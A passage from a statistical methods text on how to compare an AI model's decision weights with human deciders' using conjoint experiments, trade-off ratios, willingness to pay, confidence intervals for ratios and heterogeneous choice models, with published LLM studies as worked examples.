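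The paper describes the design as full factorial, but the attribute levels it lists multiply to 21,600 profiles, twice the number it reports. Either one of the two-level attributes did not vary, or half of the combinations are missing. If half are missing, the choice of which to omit could have introduced correlations between the attributes.

Hoffmann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, scored every pair three times and averaged the scores. Only 2.48% of the pairs received different scores across the three runs, and never by more than one point. They then fitted a linear regression to the averages. Each weight is the change in score relative to a reference profile, a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match with the brief:

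| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | -2.25 |
| No history on the platform | -1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | -0.7 |
| One past project, no badge | -0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires on-site work | -0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | -0.3 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | -0.3 to -0.6 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
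| Bachelor's degree | -0.06 |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The penalty for a low daily rate is surprising because a cheaper freelancer should be more attractive, all else being equal. Some of Gemini's written justifications described a low rate as a sign of inexperience, even though the profile stated the freelancer's experience.

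The regression had an R² of 0.90, and a random forest, which can pick up interactions, reached 0.93 on the same data. A weighted sum therefore describes Gemini's scores well. Gemini nearly always gave the same case the same score, so most of the remaining 10% of the variance must be regular behavior that a weighted sum does not capture, as in Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models.

The ranking of the attributes depends partly on which levels the researchers chose. Experience ranks first in a test where the junior developers had one year of it and the job required five. With three years, their penalty would presumably have been smaller. An auditor comparing these weights with those of human recruiters therefore has to use the same levels for both.

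The task can also affect the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank groups of three profiles for the same brief, then expressed each weight as a share of the total. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while the shares of experience and reputation fell considerably. Names, education and the prestige of past employers gained influence. Some of those gains could be an artifact, because the shares add up to one, so when some fall, others must rise. The ranking prompt printed in the appendix is identical to the scoring prompt, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Even so, an auditor should not compare an AI's scores with recruiters' rankings, since the difference in task could account for a difference in weights.

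In a second occupation, writing web content for search engines, the R² was 0.865 and skills mattered much more. Profiles with female names received significantly lower scores on average, although the same model had shown no average gender gap when scoring developers.

Hoffmann and colleagues also explain how to repeat the experiment with human recruiters, but they did not run that version. Recruiters would rate the same invented profiles under a method called Incentivized Resume Rating. They would know that the profiles are invented, but also that their ratings determine which real freelancers the platform later recommends to them, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. So far, the study describes Gemini's weights but does not show whether recruiters share them.

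The human half would have to be much smaller. If each recruiter rated 40 profiles, scoring all 172,800 pairs once would take 4,320 recruiters. A random selection of profiles would be enough to estimate average weights, but in a set of 40, attributes that are independent in the full design would typically still have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative. The simplest remedy for the comparison is to have the AI score exactly the profiles that each recruiter saw.

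### Testing the method on known weights

A regression returns weights even when the cases are unsuitable, so it is useful to test it on known weights, as in *Self-Interpretability*. The experimenters invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each random weights between -100 and 100 for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent at a temperature of zero.

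The agents always chose the option with the higher weighted sum, so a model that learned this rule perfectly could cause separation. The experimenters therefore used a Bayesian regression with a standard normal prior on each weight. The prior acts much like a ridge penalty with a λ of 1. It keeps the weights finite, but makes only their relative sizes informative.

The correlations between fitted and target weights, 0.84 and 0.87, may be below 1 because the models learned the target weights imperfectly, because the regression estimated the learned weights imperfectly from 50 choices, or both. We can't separate these errors from the correlations alone. Simulating choices directly from the target weights and running the same regression on them would show how much error the regression introduces. Buchanan and Foster could test their trained copies of Llama more precisely because they could read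 the model's log-odds instead of estimating them from choices.

An auditor can run a similar simulation before comparing any real deciders. It requires only the officers' 300 files and a program that decides them using weights the auditor has chosen, plus some random variation. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how closely the regression recovers the chosen weights from those files. If the regression can't distinguish weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the auditor needs different cases.

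Asking the AI for its weights is a poor substitute for fitting them to its decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, the weights that the two models reported correlated with their fitted weights at only 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. An auditor could use such reports to decide which cues to vary, but would still have to check the reports against the AI's decisions.

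### The cost of constructed cases

Combining cues independently produces some strange cases. In Hoffmann and colleagues' design, a developer with one year of experience can have a top reputation and ask for €500 a day. A recruiter might suspect a mistake or stop taking the exercise seriously, and an LLM might invent an explanation it would never need for a real profile. The auditor then learns how the decider treats cases it will rarely meet.

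Leaving out a few implausible combinations often reduces precision only slightly. If the auditor drops applicants with high income and arrears from the four kinds at the loan desk, the two cues correlate at -0.5 among the remaining three. This correlation increases the standard errors by only about 15% for the same number of cases. But the auditor can no longer estimate an interaction between the cues, because no remaining applicant has both high income and arrears.

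Written cases may also represent the job poorly even when every combination of cues is plausible. Yang and colleagues had their nurses judge the same patients again using a computerized mannequin that breathed, moaned and had a bedside monitor. The nurses' judgments correlated with the real patients' outcomes at 0.50, compared with 0.55 on paper. Respiration rate received about the same share of the total weight, 0.57 on paper and 0.56 with the mannequin. This is mildly reassuring about written cases, but Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which general practitioners' answers to written cases were unrelated to how often they referred patients.

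Yang and colleagues kept the number of cases small partly because boredom and habituation can change the way people judge. They included real patients with correlated cues so that the cases would resemble the nurses' work, but this led to the large standard errors. A longer set might have made the estimates more precise, but it might also have bored the nurses enough to change the policy being estimated.

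Interactions between cues are harder to notice, because a model with one weight per cue can hide them completely. Suppose a guarantor adds 1 point to the officers' rating of an applicant in arrears and nothing to anyone else's, while the AI adds 0.5 points for everyone. In a factorial design, half of the applicants are in arrears, so the fitted weight of a guarantor is 0.5 for both the officers and the AI. In the desk's real files, perhaps 10% of applicants are in arrears. If guarantors are equally common in both groups, the officers' fitted weight is 0.1 and the AI's is still 0.5.

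Hoffmann and colleagues found small interactions of this kind behind the average effect of almost zero for Arabic names. When everything else matched the brief, an Arabic name lowered the score Gemini gave by 0.026. It raised the score by 0.045 if the freelancer lacked experience, and lowered it by 0.094 if the freelancer had no history on the platform. These differences are tiny compared with the penalty of 2.25 for inexperience, but an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed them.

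Fitting the interactions solves the problem for an AI that can decide thousands of cases, but it is harder to do for people. With ten two-level cues, a model that includes every pairwise interaction has 55 weights (10 for the cues and 45 for the pairs), too many to estimate from one officer's judgments of 40 cases. The auditor has to pool judgments from several officers or decide in advance which few interactions to test.

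## Comparing ratios of weights

An auditor can remove the scale from a comparison by dividing one fitted weight by another from the same model. Every fitted weight is an underlying weight divided by the scale s, so s cancels:

trade-off ratio = (a₂/s) / (a₁/s) = a₂/a₁

At the loan desk, the ratio of the arrears weight to the income weight is -1/0.5 = -2 for the officers, -4/2 = -2 for AI A, and -0.25/0.5 = -0.5 for AI B. AI A therefore trades off arrears against income at the same rate as the officers, while AI B does not.

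The ratio also cancels κ, the factor that converts an LLM's utility into token scores. Overfitting should not change the ratio much, and neither should unrecorded factors that are unrelated to the cues. However, lasso can change it considerably, as can unrecorded factors that correlate with a cue.

The ratio leaves out the intercept. Suppose a third AI has the officers' weights but an intercept of -3. Its ratio is also -2, but it approves only 8% of applicants with high income and no arrears, while the officers approve 62%.

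### Willingness to pay

If one of the cues is a price, dividing by its weight expresses the other cues in money. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, define willingness to pay as a ratio of this kind. With a minus sign, because a higher price normally makes an option less attractive, it is

willingness to pay = -(weight of the feature) / (weight of the price)

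If breakfast adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing a hotel room and each extra dollar subtracts 0.03, breakfast is worth $20, because a $20 increase in price would cancel its effect.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method on three LLMs. Each model acted as a traveler's assistant and chose between two rooms in 240 pairs, at a temperature of zero. The rooms differed in six features and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. For comparison, the study used values that Masiero, Heo and Pan had estimated for human hotel guests in 2015. These are the results for three of the features:

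| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight of club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 | |
| Fitted weight of price | -1.17 | -3.12 | -13.25 | |
| Willingness to pay for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| For free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| For a harbor view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |

Gemini's weight for club access is five times Llama's, but its price weight is eleven times Llama's, so its willingness to pay for club access is less than half of Llama's. The fitted weights are per standard deviation, which is 0.5 for club access and about HK$566 for the price. Gemini's willingness to pay is therefore (9.94/0.5) / (13.25/566), or HK$849.

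All three models valued the club and free cancellation more than the guests did, and the view less. The prompt's long description of the club may explain part of this difference. When Reusens and colleagues shortened it, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They did not report confidence intervals for willingness to pay. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, so gaps of a few hundred Hong Kong dollars between models may not be meaningful.

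### When the divisor is close to zero

Some of the other values in the study are bizarre. When the prompt added that the traveler's company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. When the prompt also included three examples of the traveler choosing the more expensive room, the price weight turned positive and every willingness to pay became negative.

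A traveler who isn't paying has little reason to care about the price, so the price weight should be close to zero, and dividing by it gives erratic results. If the weight of the club is 2 and the price weight moves from -0.02 to -0.01, willingness to pay doubles from 100 to 200. At a price weight of 0.01, it becomes -200. Estimation error alone can easily cause changes this small in the price weight.

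An interval for the ratio should make this uncertainty visible. The delta method treats the ratio as approximately linear in the two weights. Let b₁ be the divisor, b₂ the other weight, r̂ = b₂/b₁ their estimated ratio, v₁ and v₂ the variances of the two estimates, and v₁₂ their covariance. The 95% interval is

r̂ ± 1.96 × |r̂| × √(v₁/b₁² + v₂/b₂² - 2v₁₂/(b₁b₂))

Fieller's method instead tests every possible ratio r. If r is the true ratio, then b₂ - r × b₁ should differ from zero only by chance. The 95% set contains every r for which

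(b₂ - r × b₁)² ≤ 1.96² × (v₂ - 2r × v₁₂ + r² × v₁)

Suppose the officers' 300 files contain equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant. The standard errors of both weights are then about 0.24, and the covariance is close to zero. The estimated ratio is -2 with either method, but the intervals are very different:

| Method | 95% interval for the officers' ratio |
|---|---|
| Delta | -4.1 to 0.1 |
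| Fieller | -34 to -0.8 |

The delta interval includes zero, the ratio at which arrears don't matter, even though the arrears weight is more than four standard errors from zero. It also includes AI B's ratio of -0.5, so an auditor relying on it could not rule out that B makes the same trade-off as the officers. Fieller's interval correctly excludes B's ratio. Its lower end is so low because the income weight is only about two standard errors from zero, so the true weight could be tiny.

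With about 255 files, both standard errors would be 0.26, and the income weight would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Fieller's set would then contain every ratio below -0.74 or above 104. It would include the large positive ratios because the income weight might be slightly negative. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) explains that the set is an ordinary interval only if the divisor differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it contains either all values outside a limited range, as it does here, or every possible value.

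Franz accepts sets like these as a sign that the data contain little or no information about the ratio at that confidence level. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (Schweder and Hjort, 2002) mentions an estimate for Norway of how much an index of monetary conditions should weight the interest rate relative to the exchange rate. The 95% interval ran from zero to infinity, the whole permitted range. Schweder and Hjort call this "an embarrassing conceptual problem," because an interval that covers every possibility ought to have 100% confidence. But any method that always gives a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. The same can happen to an auditor's reported intervals if the auditor calculates Fieller sets but reports only the finite ones.

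Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, argue that the standard error of willingness to pay is undefined because the true price weight could be arbitrarily close to zero. They propose forcing the price weight to be negative. Daly and colleagues reply that this argument confuses the distribution of an estimate with the distribution of a preference in a population. They say the delta method gives the correct standard error in large samples. They also object that forcing the sign would hide a positive price weight, which can be a sign of a problem with the data or the model. The hotel study supports this objection, since its positive price weights showed where the method had failed.

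But 300 files are not a large sample for a divisor this weak. Carson and Czajkowski cite a rule from the statistician D. J. Finney that the delta method is adequate only if the divisor is at least 8.75 standard errors from zero. The officers would need about 5,300 files to meet that threshold. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, found that the delta and Fieller methods gave similar and reasonably accurate intervals in most simulations. But according to Carson and Czajkowski, most simulation studies have assumed a highly significant divisor. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports that delta intervals can miss the true ratio too often when the divisor is close to zero, even in fairly large samples.

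An auditor can make the result easier to read by dividing by the cue with the stronger weight. The officers' income weight divided by their arrears weight is -0.5, with a Fieller interval from -1.25 to -0.03. This interval contains the same information as the one from -34 to -0.8, and it means that high income counts for between 3% and 125% as much as arrears. The auditor should choose the divisor before seeing the AI's results and use the same one for both deciders.

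### Cosine similarity

With a dozen cues there are 66 pairs of weights to divide, so researchers often summarize the whole comparison in one number. Cosine similarity treats each decider's weights as an arrow with one coordinate per cue and measures the angle between the two arrows. For weights aᵢ and bᵢ it is

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying all of one decider's weights by a positive number changes the length of its arrow but not the direction, so the cosine ignores scale. A common alternative, the mean absolute deviation, averages the absolute differences between corresponding weights and does depend on scale. The two measures disagree about which AI is closer to the officers:

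| Compared with the officers | Cosine similarity | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI A | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| AI B | 0.80 | 0.375 |

A cosine of 0.80 may sound high, but B leans towards approving applicants with high income and arrears, whom the officers usually refuse.

The cosine also depends on the units of the cues. If the auditor codes high income as 10 instead of 1, all the income weights shrink to a tenth. The cosine between B and the officers then rises to 0.99, although no decisions have changed. Standardizing the cues gives them a common unit but makes the result depend on the case mix.

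For cues with several categories, the cosine also depends on which category is the reference. Suppose the officers score renters and people who live with family 1 point lower than homeowners, while the AI scores only renters 1 point lower. With homeowners as the reference, the officers' weights for renters and people who live with family are (-1, -1) and the AI's are (-1, 0), so the cosine is 0.71. With people who live with family as the reference, the officers' weights for homeowners and renters are (1, 0) and the AI's are (0, -1), so the cosine is 0.

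### XChoice and the use of time

Qi and colleagues used both measures in XChoice. They gave five LLMs the respondents' characteristics from 4,307 American Time Use Survey records. The models divided the 1,440 minutes of a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. For the people and for each model, Qi and colleagues estimated how ten cues, such as age and earnings, affected the time spent on each of the first three activities relative to "other."

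This table shows their mean absolute deviations from the human weights, along with cosines recalculated from the published weights. The cosines in parentheses leave out two cues, the indicators for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders:

| Model | Mean absolute deviation | Cosine: leisure | Cosine: sleep and personal care | Cosine: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.094 | 0.63 (0.67) | 0.53 (0.48) | 0.78 (0.76) |
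| DeepSeek V3 | 0.126 | 0.42 (0.62) | -0.15 (0.07) | -0.18 (0.49) |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.27) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.180 | 0.08 (0.42) | -0.24 (0.21) | 0.09 (0.42) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.189 | -0.02 (0.69) | -0.35 (0.16) | -0.24 (0.54) |

All the negative cosines disappear when the cues for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders are left out, although Qi and colleagues interpret the negative values as systematic differences in how the models weight the cues. Leaving these two cues out also moves Qwen from the worst match on leisure to the best. The groups make up only 0.8% and 0.2% of the records, and the human weight for Pacific Islanders on leisure is 0.130, with a margin of error of 0.795. Qi and colleagues left both groups out of their main charts because the estimates were too unstable, but the cosines give these weights the same influence as the precise ones. The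 two cues also account for 42% of the total absolute deviation. Claude is the closest match overall on either measure, but the ranking of the other models is much less secure.

Marital status is another doubtful case. Qi and colleagues single it out as one of the largest mismatches, but the prompt in their appendix gives only sex, age, race, education and income. If the models received that prompt, they had no direct information about marital status, and their weights on it can only reflect correlated cues, such as age.

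The published formula also conflicts with the survey data. It gives each activity a share of the day equal to that activity's weighted sum of the cues divided by the total of all four sums. Qi and colleagues set all the weights for "other" to zero to make it the reference activity, so the formula predicts that everyone spends zero minutes on other activities, while the survey average is 349 minutes. The appendix does not resolve the contradiction.

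The published weights don't work in this formula for the remaining activities either. For a married white man of average age, education and earnings, the human sums are -0.247 for leisure, 0.426 for sleep and -0.381 for work. Dividing each by their total of -0.202 would mean that he sleeps for -211% of the day. The weights make more sense in the softmax rule, the formula that LLMs use to draw tokens. Setting one activity's weights to zero is harmless there, because e⁰ is 1. Under this rule, the same man would spend 20% of the day on leisure, 38% on sleep, 17% on work and 25% on other activities, close to the survey averages of 18%, 40%, 17% and 24%. Qi and colleagues therefore probably estimated a softmax model but printed a different formula.

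Even then, the cosines depend on which activity is the reference. In a softmax model, an auditor can switch the reference from "other" to sleep by subtracting the sleep weights from the work weights. This leaves the predicted shares unchanged but lowers Claude's cosine for work from 0.78 to 0.29.

### Two sensitivities that rise or fall together

Ratios can also show whether a single decider changes its trade-offs between contexts. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this in about 140,000 trials in which 12 LLMs chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts described the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a demanding project, and others as practical, such as replacing a worn-out knife. According to a theory of human choice by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, describing a purchase as a pleasure should make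 people attend more to quality relative to price.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a pleasure. To find out why, Sun and colleagues varied the prices and the quality separately and measured how strongly each affected the difference between the model's scores for the two products. They could do this for the ten models that revealed their scores. With five types of prompt, this gave 50 combinations of model and prompt type:

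| Change when the purchase is a pleasure | Share of combinations | Quality weight relative to price weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality | 26% | rises, as predicted |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% | falls |
| More sensitive to both, or less sensitive to both | 62% | could rise, fall or stay the same |

Sun and colleagues counted only the first row as human-like and concluded that context does not reliably change how LLMs weigh price and quality. The 62% of combinations in which both sensitivities rose or both fell do not support this conclusion by themselves, because a change in κ would also move both in the same direction.

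The theory makes a prediction about the ratio of the two sensitivities, so the ratio needs checking. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 2 for quality and 1 for price when the purchase is practical, a ratio of 2. If both fall by 40% when the purchase is for pleasure, the ratio is still 2 and the trade-off has not changed. If quality falls to 1.8 and price to 0.6, the ratio rises to 3, as the theory predicts, but the combination still counts as a failure. The share of combinations in which the ratio moved in the predicted direction could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Sun and colleagues rescaled the scores to compare models, but they used one factor per model, which cannot remove a change in κ between contexts.

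A change in κ alone can't explain why the models chose the premium product more often. Most of them answered at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the option with the higher score, and changing κ multiplies both scores by the same positive number, which doesn't affect which one is higher. Either the ratio changed or the pleasure prompts added a fixed bonus to the premium product's score, whatever its price and quality. Calculating the ratio in each context, with a Fieller interval, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

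## Heterogeneous choice models

A trade-off ratio compares two weights at a time, while a heterogeneous choice model fits all the weights of both deciders together and estimates how far their scales differ. An auditor can use it to test whether a single difference of scale explains every difference between the officers' coefficients and the AI's. If it does, the coefficients give no evidence that the officers and the AI make different trade-offs.

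### Testing for a common scale

Allison developed the test on the records of 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had worked as assistant professors at US universities. Each year that a scientist spent at that rank counts as one case, which gives 1,741 cases for the men and 1,056 for the women. Separate logit models of promotion produced these weights:

| Cue | Men | Women | Women's weight divided by men's |
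|---|---|---|---|
| Years at the rank | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years squared | -0.143 | -0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Number of articles | 0.0737 | 0.0340 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of current department | -0.431 | -0.371 | 0.86 |

All five of the women's weights are closer to zero than the men's. A conventional test, which assumes equal scales, shows a significant difference only in the weight on articles. But more varied careers among the women could have shrunk all of their weights.

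The test compares the fit of two models. One gives men and women the same underlying weights, but separate intercepts and different scales. It sets the men's scale to 1 and the women's to 1 / (1 + δ), so that for women

log-odds of promotion = (1 + δ) × (a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ...)

Each of the women's fitted weights is then 1 + δ times the men's. The best estimate of δ is -0.26, which makes the women's weights 74% of the men's and their scale about 35% larger. The other model lets every weight differ, as in the table. It has four more parameters, so it must fit at least as well, and twice its gain in log-likelihood is 7.10. If the underlying weights were equal, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), so Allison could not reject the hypothesis that only the scales differ.

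If the auditor also forces the scales to be equal, the same comparison gives a test statistic of 11.60 with five extra parameters, and a p-value of about 0.04. With δ added, the difference between the sexes is no longer significant.

This is weak evidence that the weights are equal. The log-likelihoods that Allison lists for other values of δ imply a 95% interval from about -0.02 to -0.45, so the women's scale could be anywhere from 2% to 80% larger than the men's. Another version of the model, which lets the article weight differ but keeps the other four equal, estimates the underlying weight of an article at 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to about 90% of the men's weight, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a severe penalty for women.

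An auditor can run the overall test with ordinary logit software. The auditor puts the officers' and the AI's decisions in one file, multiplies the cues in the AI's cases by a trial value of 1 + δ, and fits a single logit model with separate intercepts. The auditor repeats this for a range of values and keeps the one that gives the best fit.

### One underlying weight has to be equal

Two deciders and five cues give ten fitted weights. If the underlying weights and the scales can all differ, the auditor has to estimate eleven numbers (ten underlying weights and the ratio of the scales) from those ten. Allison solves this by assuming that at least one cue has the same underlying weight for both deciders. The ratio of that cue's two fitted weights then gives the ratio of the scales, which the auditor can use to put the other weights on a common scale.

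The conclusion can depend on which cue the auditor assumes has the same underlying weight for the officers and the AI. At the loan desk, the officers' fitted weights are 0.5 for high income and -1 for arrears, and AI B's are 0.5 and -0.25. If the auditor assumes that both give income the same underlying weight, their scales must be equal, and B gives arrears a quarter of the officers' weight. If the auditor assumes that both give arrears the same underlying weight, B's scale must be four times the officers', and B gives income four times their weight. Both assumptions predict exactly the same decisions, so the auditor cannot tell from the decisions whether B gives less weight to arrears than the officers do or more weight to income.

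The overall test covers all the trade-off ratios jointly, so the auditor does not have to choose among them. It tests whether the AI's weights are all the same multiple of the officers' weights, which is true only if all of their trade-off ratios agree. Five cues have four independent ratios, which is why the biochemist test has four extra parameters. The overall test never divides by a weight, so a weak cue does not make it erratic.

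Simulations in Hoetker's *Confounded Coefficients* (2004) show this equivalence. They used two cues and two groups. One group had a 40% larger scale and gave one cue 20% more underlying weight. With 1,000 cases, the overall test detected the difference in weights in 61.9% of the datasets, and a direct test of the ratio detected it in 61.4%. With 100 cases, the direct test also found a difference in 33% of the datasets where the ratios were identical, so it is a poor choice for small samples.

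Testing the weight of a particular cue is riskier, because the auditor must assume that some of the other weights are the same for the AI and the officers. Allison acknowledges that there is no foolproof way to tell from the fitted weights which ones are. An auditor who wants to say that the AI gives arrears less weight than the officers did should repeat the analysis several times, holding the weights of different cues equal each time. If the answer changes, the auditor should report only the ratios.

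### Letting the scale vary between cases

Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that the original method can have serious problems and that researchers should not apply it routinely. It is a special case of a wider class, also called location-scale models:

P(approval) = g((b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...) / exp(c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + ...))

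In a logit model, g converts log-odds into a probability. The top of the fraction, called the choice equation, contains the cues and their weights. The bottom, called the variance equation, gives the scale for each case. Taking the exponential keeps the scale positive. The variance equation has no intercept because a constant there would only divide all the weights by the same number.

If the only z is an indicator for the AI, the officers' scale is 1 and the AI's is eᶜ. For AI A, c is about -1.39, which makes its scale a quarter of the officers'. The variance equation can also include the individual officer, the time of day or the size of the loan. *Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm* (Williams, 2010) describes a program for the statistics package Stata that fits such models to yes-or-no decisions and ordered ratings.

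The extra flexibility matters for the biochemists. Williams (2007), *Estimating Heterogeneous Choice Models with Stata*, used an automatic procedure to select the variables for the variance equation, and it picked the number of articles instead of sex. A plausible reason is that universities rarely promote people with few articles, while promotion for people with many articles depends on other things.

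An even simpler explanation is that the original model wrongly assumes every additional article raises the log-odds by the same amount. In a 2024 handout on Allison's data, Williams started with an ordinary logit model in which each article added 0.072 to a man's log-odds and 0.038 less to a woman's, a significant difference. Adding the square of the number of articles reduced this difference to 0.005 (p = 0.81). The squared term improved the fit far more than δ did, raising twice the log-likelihood by 24.9, compared with 4.5 for δ in the model with equal weights.

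In the fitted curve, each additional article helps less than the one before, and the benefit disappears at about 30 articles. Two groups can follow this same curve and still have different slopes if an analyst fits a straight line to each, because the group whose members have published more will have a flatter line. The debate about whether the women faced unequal treatment or had more residual variation may therefore have started from a difference that required neither explanation. An auditor who gives the officers and the AI the same cases is less likely to make this mistake, but should still check for curves and interactions before attributing a difference to the scale.

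### Plotting one set of weights against the other

Market researchers face the same problem when they compare choices from two surveys, or from a survey and real purchases. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter...*, recommend starting with a graph. For an audit, the graph would have one point per cue, with the officers' fitted weight on the horizontal axis and the AI's on the vertical axis. If only the scales differ, the points should lie close to a line through the origin whose slope is the officers' scale divided by the AI's.

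AI A's points are (0.5, 2) and (-1, -4), which lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 4. AI B's points are (0.5, 0.5) and (-1, -0.25), and no line through the origin passes through both. With a dozen cues, the graph also shows which ones fall off the line, unlike a single test statistic.

Some scatter is inevitable because both sets of weights are estimates, so the auditor runs the same overall test as in the biochemist example. If the difference is significant, the weights differ by more than scale, and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the auditor can test whether the scales are equal. That test comes second because a common multiple describes the two sets of weights only if they are roughly proportional.

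### GPT-4 and survey respondents on immigration

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) is a good study to try the graph on, although it does not use the graph itself. Mao and Zhao took data from an earlier survey in which members of the US public chose between pairs of invented immigrants, described by nine attributes such as education, occupation and country of origin. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the same kind of choice for 10,000 randomly generated pairs, and fitted the same logit model to the people's choices and to each LLM's.

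This table compares one level of each of eight attributes with its reference level:

| Attribute level | Respondents | GPT-4 | GPT-4's weight divided by respondents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an interpreter (not fluent English) | -0.84 | -1.96 | 2.3 |
| Graduate degree (not no formal education) | 0.89 | 2.45 | 2.8 |
| Doctor (not janitor) | 0.74 | 2.68 | 3.6 |
| Male (not female) | -0.13 | -0.52 | 4.0 |
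| Over five years' experience (not none) | 0.59 | 2.48 | 4.2 |
| Seeks a better job (not joining family) | -0.20 | -1.24 | 6.2 |
| Has a job contract (not going to look for work) | 0.61 | 4.39 | 7.2 |
| From Iraq (not India) | -0.63 | 0.36 | -0.6 |

Seven of the eight points lie in the same direction from the origin, and GPT-4's weights are much larger. A smaller scale could explain both, but not why one weight is 2.3 times the respondents' and another 7.2 times. The published coefficients and standard errors allow a rough version of the formal test. The best common multiple for the eight weights is about 4.5, and the test statistic is about 152, against a 5% threshold of 14. Without Iraq and the job contract, the two most obvious outliers, the best multiple falls to 3.4 and the statistic to about 39, still above the threshold of 11.

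The reversed weight for Iraq is the clearest evidence of a difference in policy, because multiplying a weight by a positive scale can't change its sign. The respondents preferred Indian applicants to otherwise identical Iraqi ones, and GPT-4 preferred the Iraqis. The exact reversal depends on using India as the reference. Compared with Germany, an Iraqi origin has a weight of -0.83 for the respondents and only 0.08 for GPT-4. But with either reference, the respondents penalized Iraqis heavily and GPT-4 did not.

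It is harder to say how GPT-4 differs on job contracts. If the auditor assumes that GPT-4 and the respondents give a graduate degree the same underlying weight, GPT-4 gives a contract 2.6 times the respondents' weight. If the auditor assumes instead that they give a contract the same underlying weight, GPT-4 gives a degree 38% of the respondents' weight. Under either assumption, a contract counts for about 0.7 times as much as a graduate degree for the respondents and 1.8 times as much for GPT-4.

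The two LLMs are easier to compare with each other. GPT-3.5's weights for a graduate degree, an interpreter and long experience are 2.21, -2.01 and 2.64, all within about 10% of GPT-4's. This suggests that the two models have similar scales. If they do, GPT-4 gives a job contract much more weight (4.39) than GPT-3.5 does (2.37).

### Percentages that inherit the scale

Mao and Zhao mostly discuss their results as percentages, which they call marginal effects. They write, for example, that having a contract instead of planning to look for work gives an immigrant a 97.5% higher probability of admission with GPT-4. Their percentages match a simple function of each coefficient b to within about half a percentage point:

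"marginal effect" = tanh(b/2) = (eᵇ - 1) / (eᵇ + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, appears because each choice is between two people. If two applicants are identical except that one has a contract, GPT-4 chooses that applicant with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ), which is 98.8% when b is 4.39, and the other with probability 1.2%. The reported 97.5% is the difference between these two probabilities. A contract raises an applicant's chance of selection by 49 percentage points, from the 50% expected if the two applicants were identical.

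The percentages depend only on b, so they are no more comparable across scales than the coefficients are. Mao and Zhao report that being a doctor instead of a janitor raises the probability by 34.9% for people and 86.8% for GPT-4, and they treat the gap as a sign that LLMs favor privileged groups. But GPT-4's preference for doctors is about as strong as one would expect from how strongly it responds to most of the other attributes. Multiplying the respondents' weight of 0.74 by the common multiple of 3.4 gives 2.52, close to GPT-4's actual weight of 2.68.

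Other occupations support their argument better. GPT-4's weight is 7.5 times the respondents' for computer programmers and 9.3 times for financial analysts. Multiplying the respondents' weights by 3.4 would give 1.16 and 0.78, well below GPT-4's weights of 2.55 and 2.14. Each gap is about three standard errors, so GPT-4 probably puts more weight on these two jobs, relative to the other attributes, than the respondents did.

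Some of the difference in scale may arise because the respondents' weights are pooled across people who disagree, while GPT-4's coefficients describe a single model. Disagreement shrinks pooled weights, as it did for the lenient and strict loan officers.

The tasks also differed. The survey question, as Mao and Zhao reproduce it, asked which immigrant the respondent would "personally prefer" to see admitted. GPT-4's prompt asked it to imagine being an immigration officer and decide which case was better for admission. People might well answer these questions differently, so the study cannot separate the effect of replacing people with GPT-4 from the effect of changing the question. It also cannot show whether GPT-4 would decide as immigration officers do, because none of the human data came from officers' decisions.

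### Errors in simulated data

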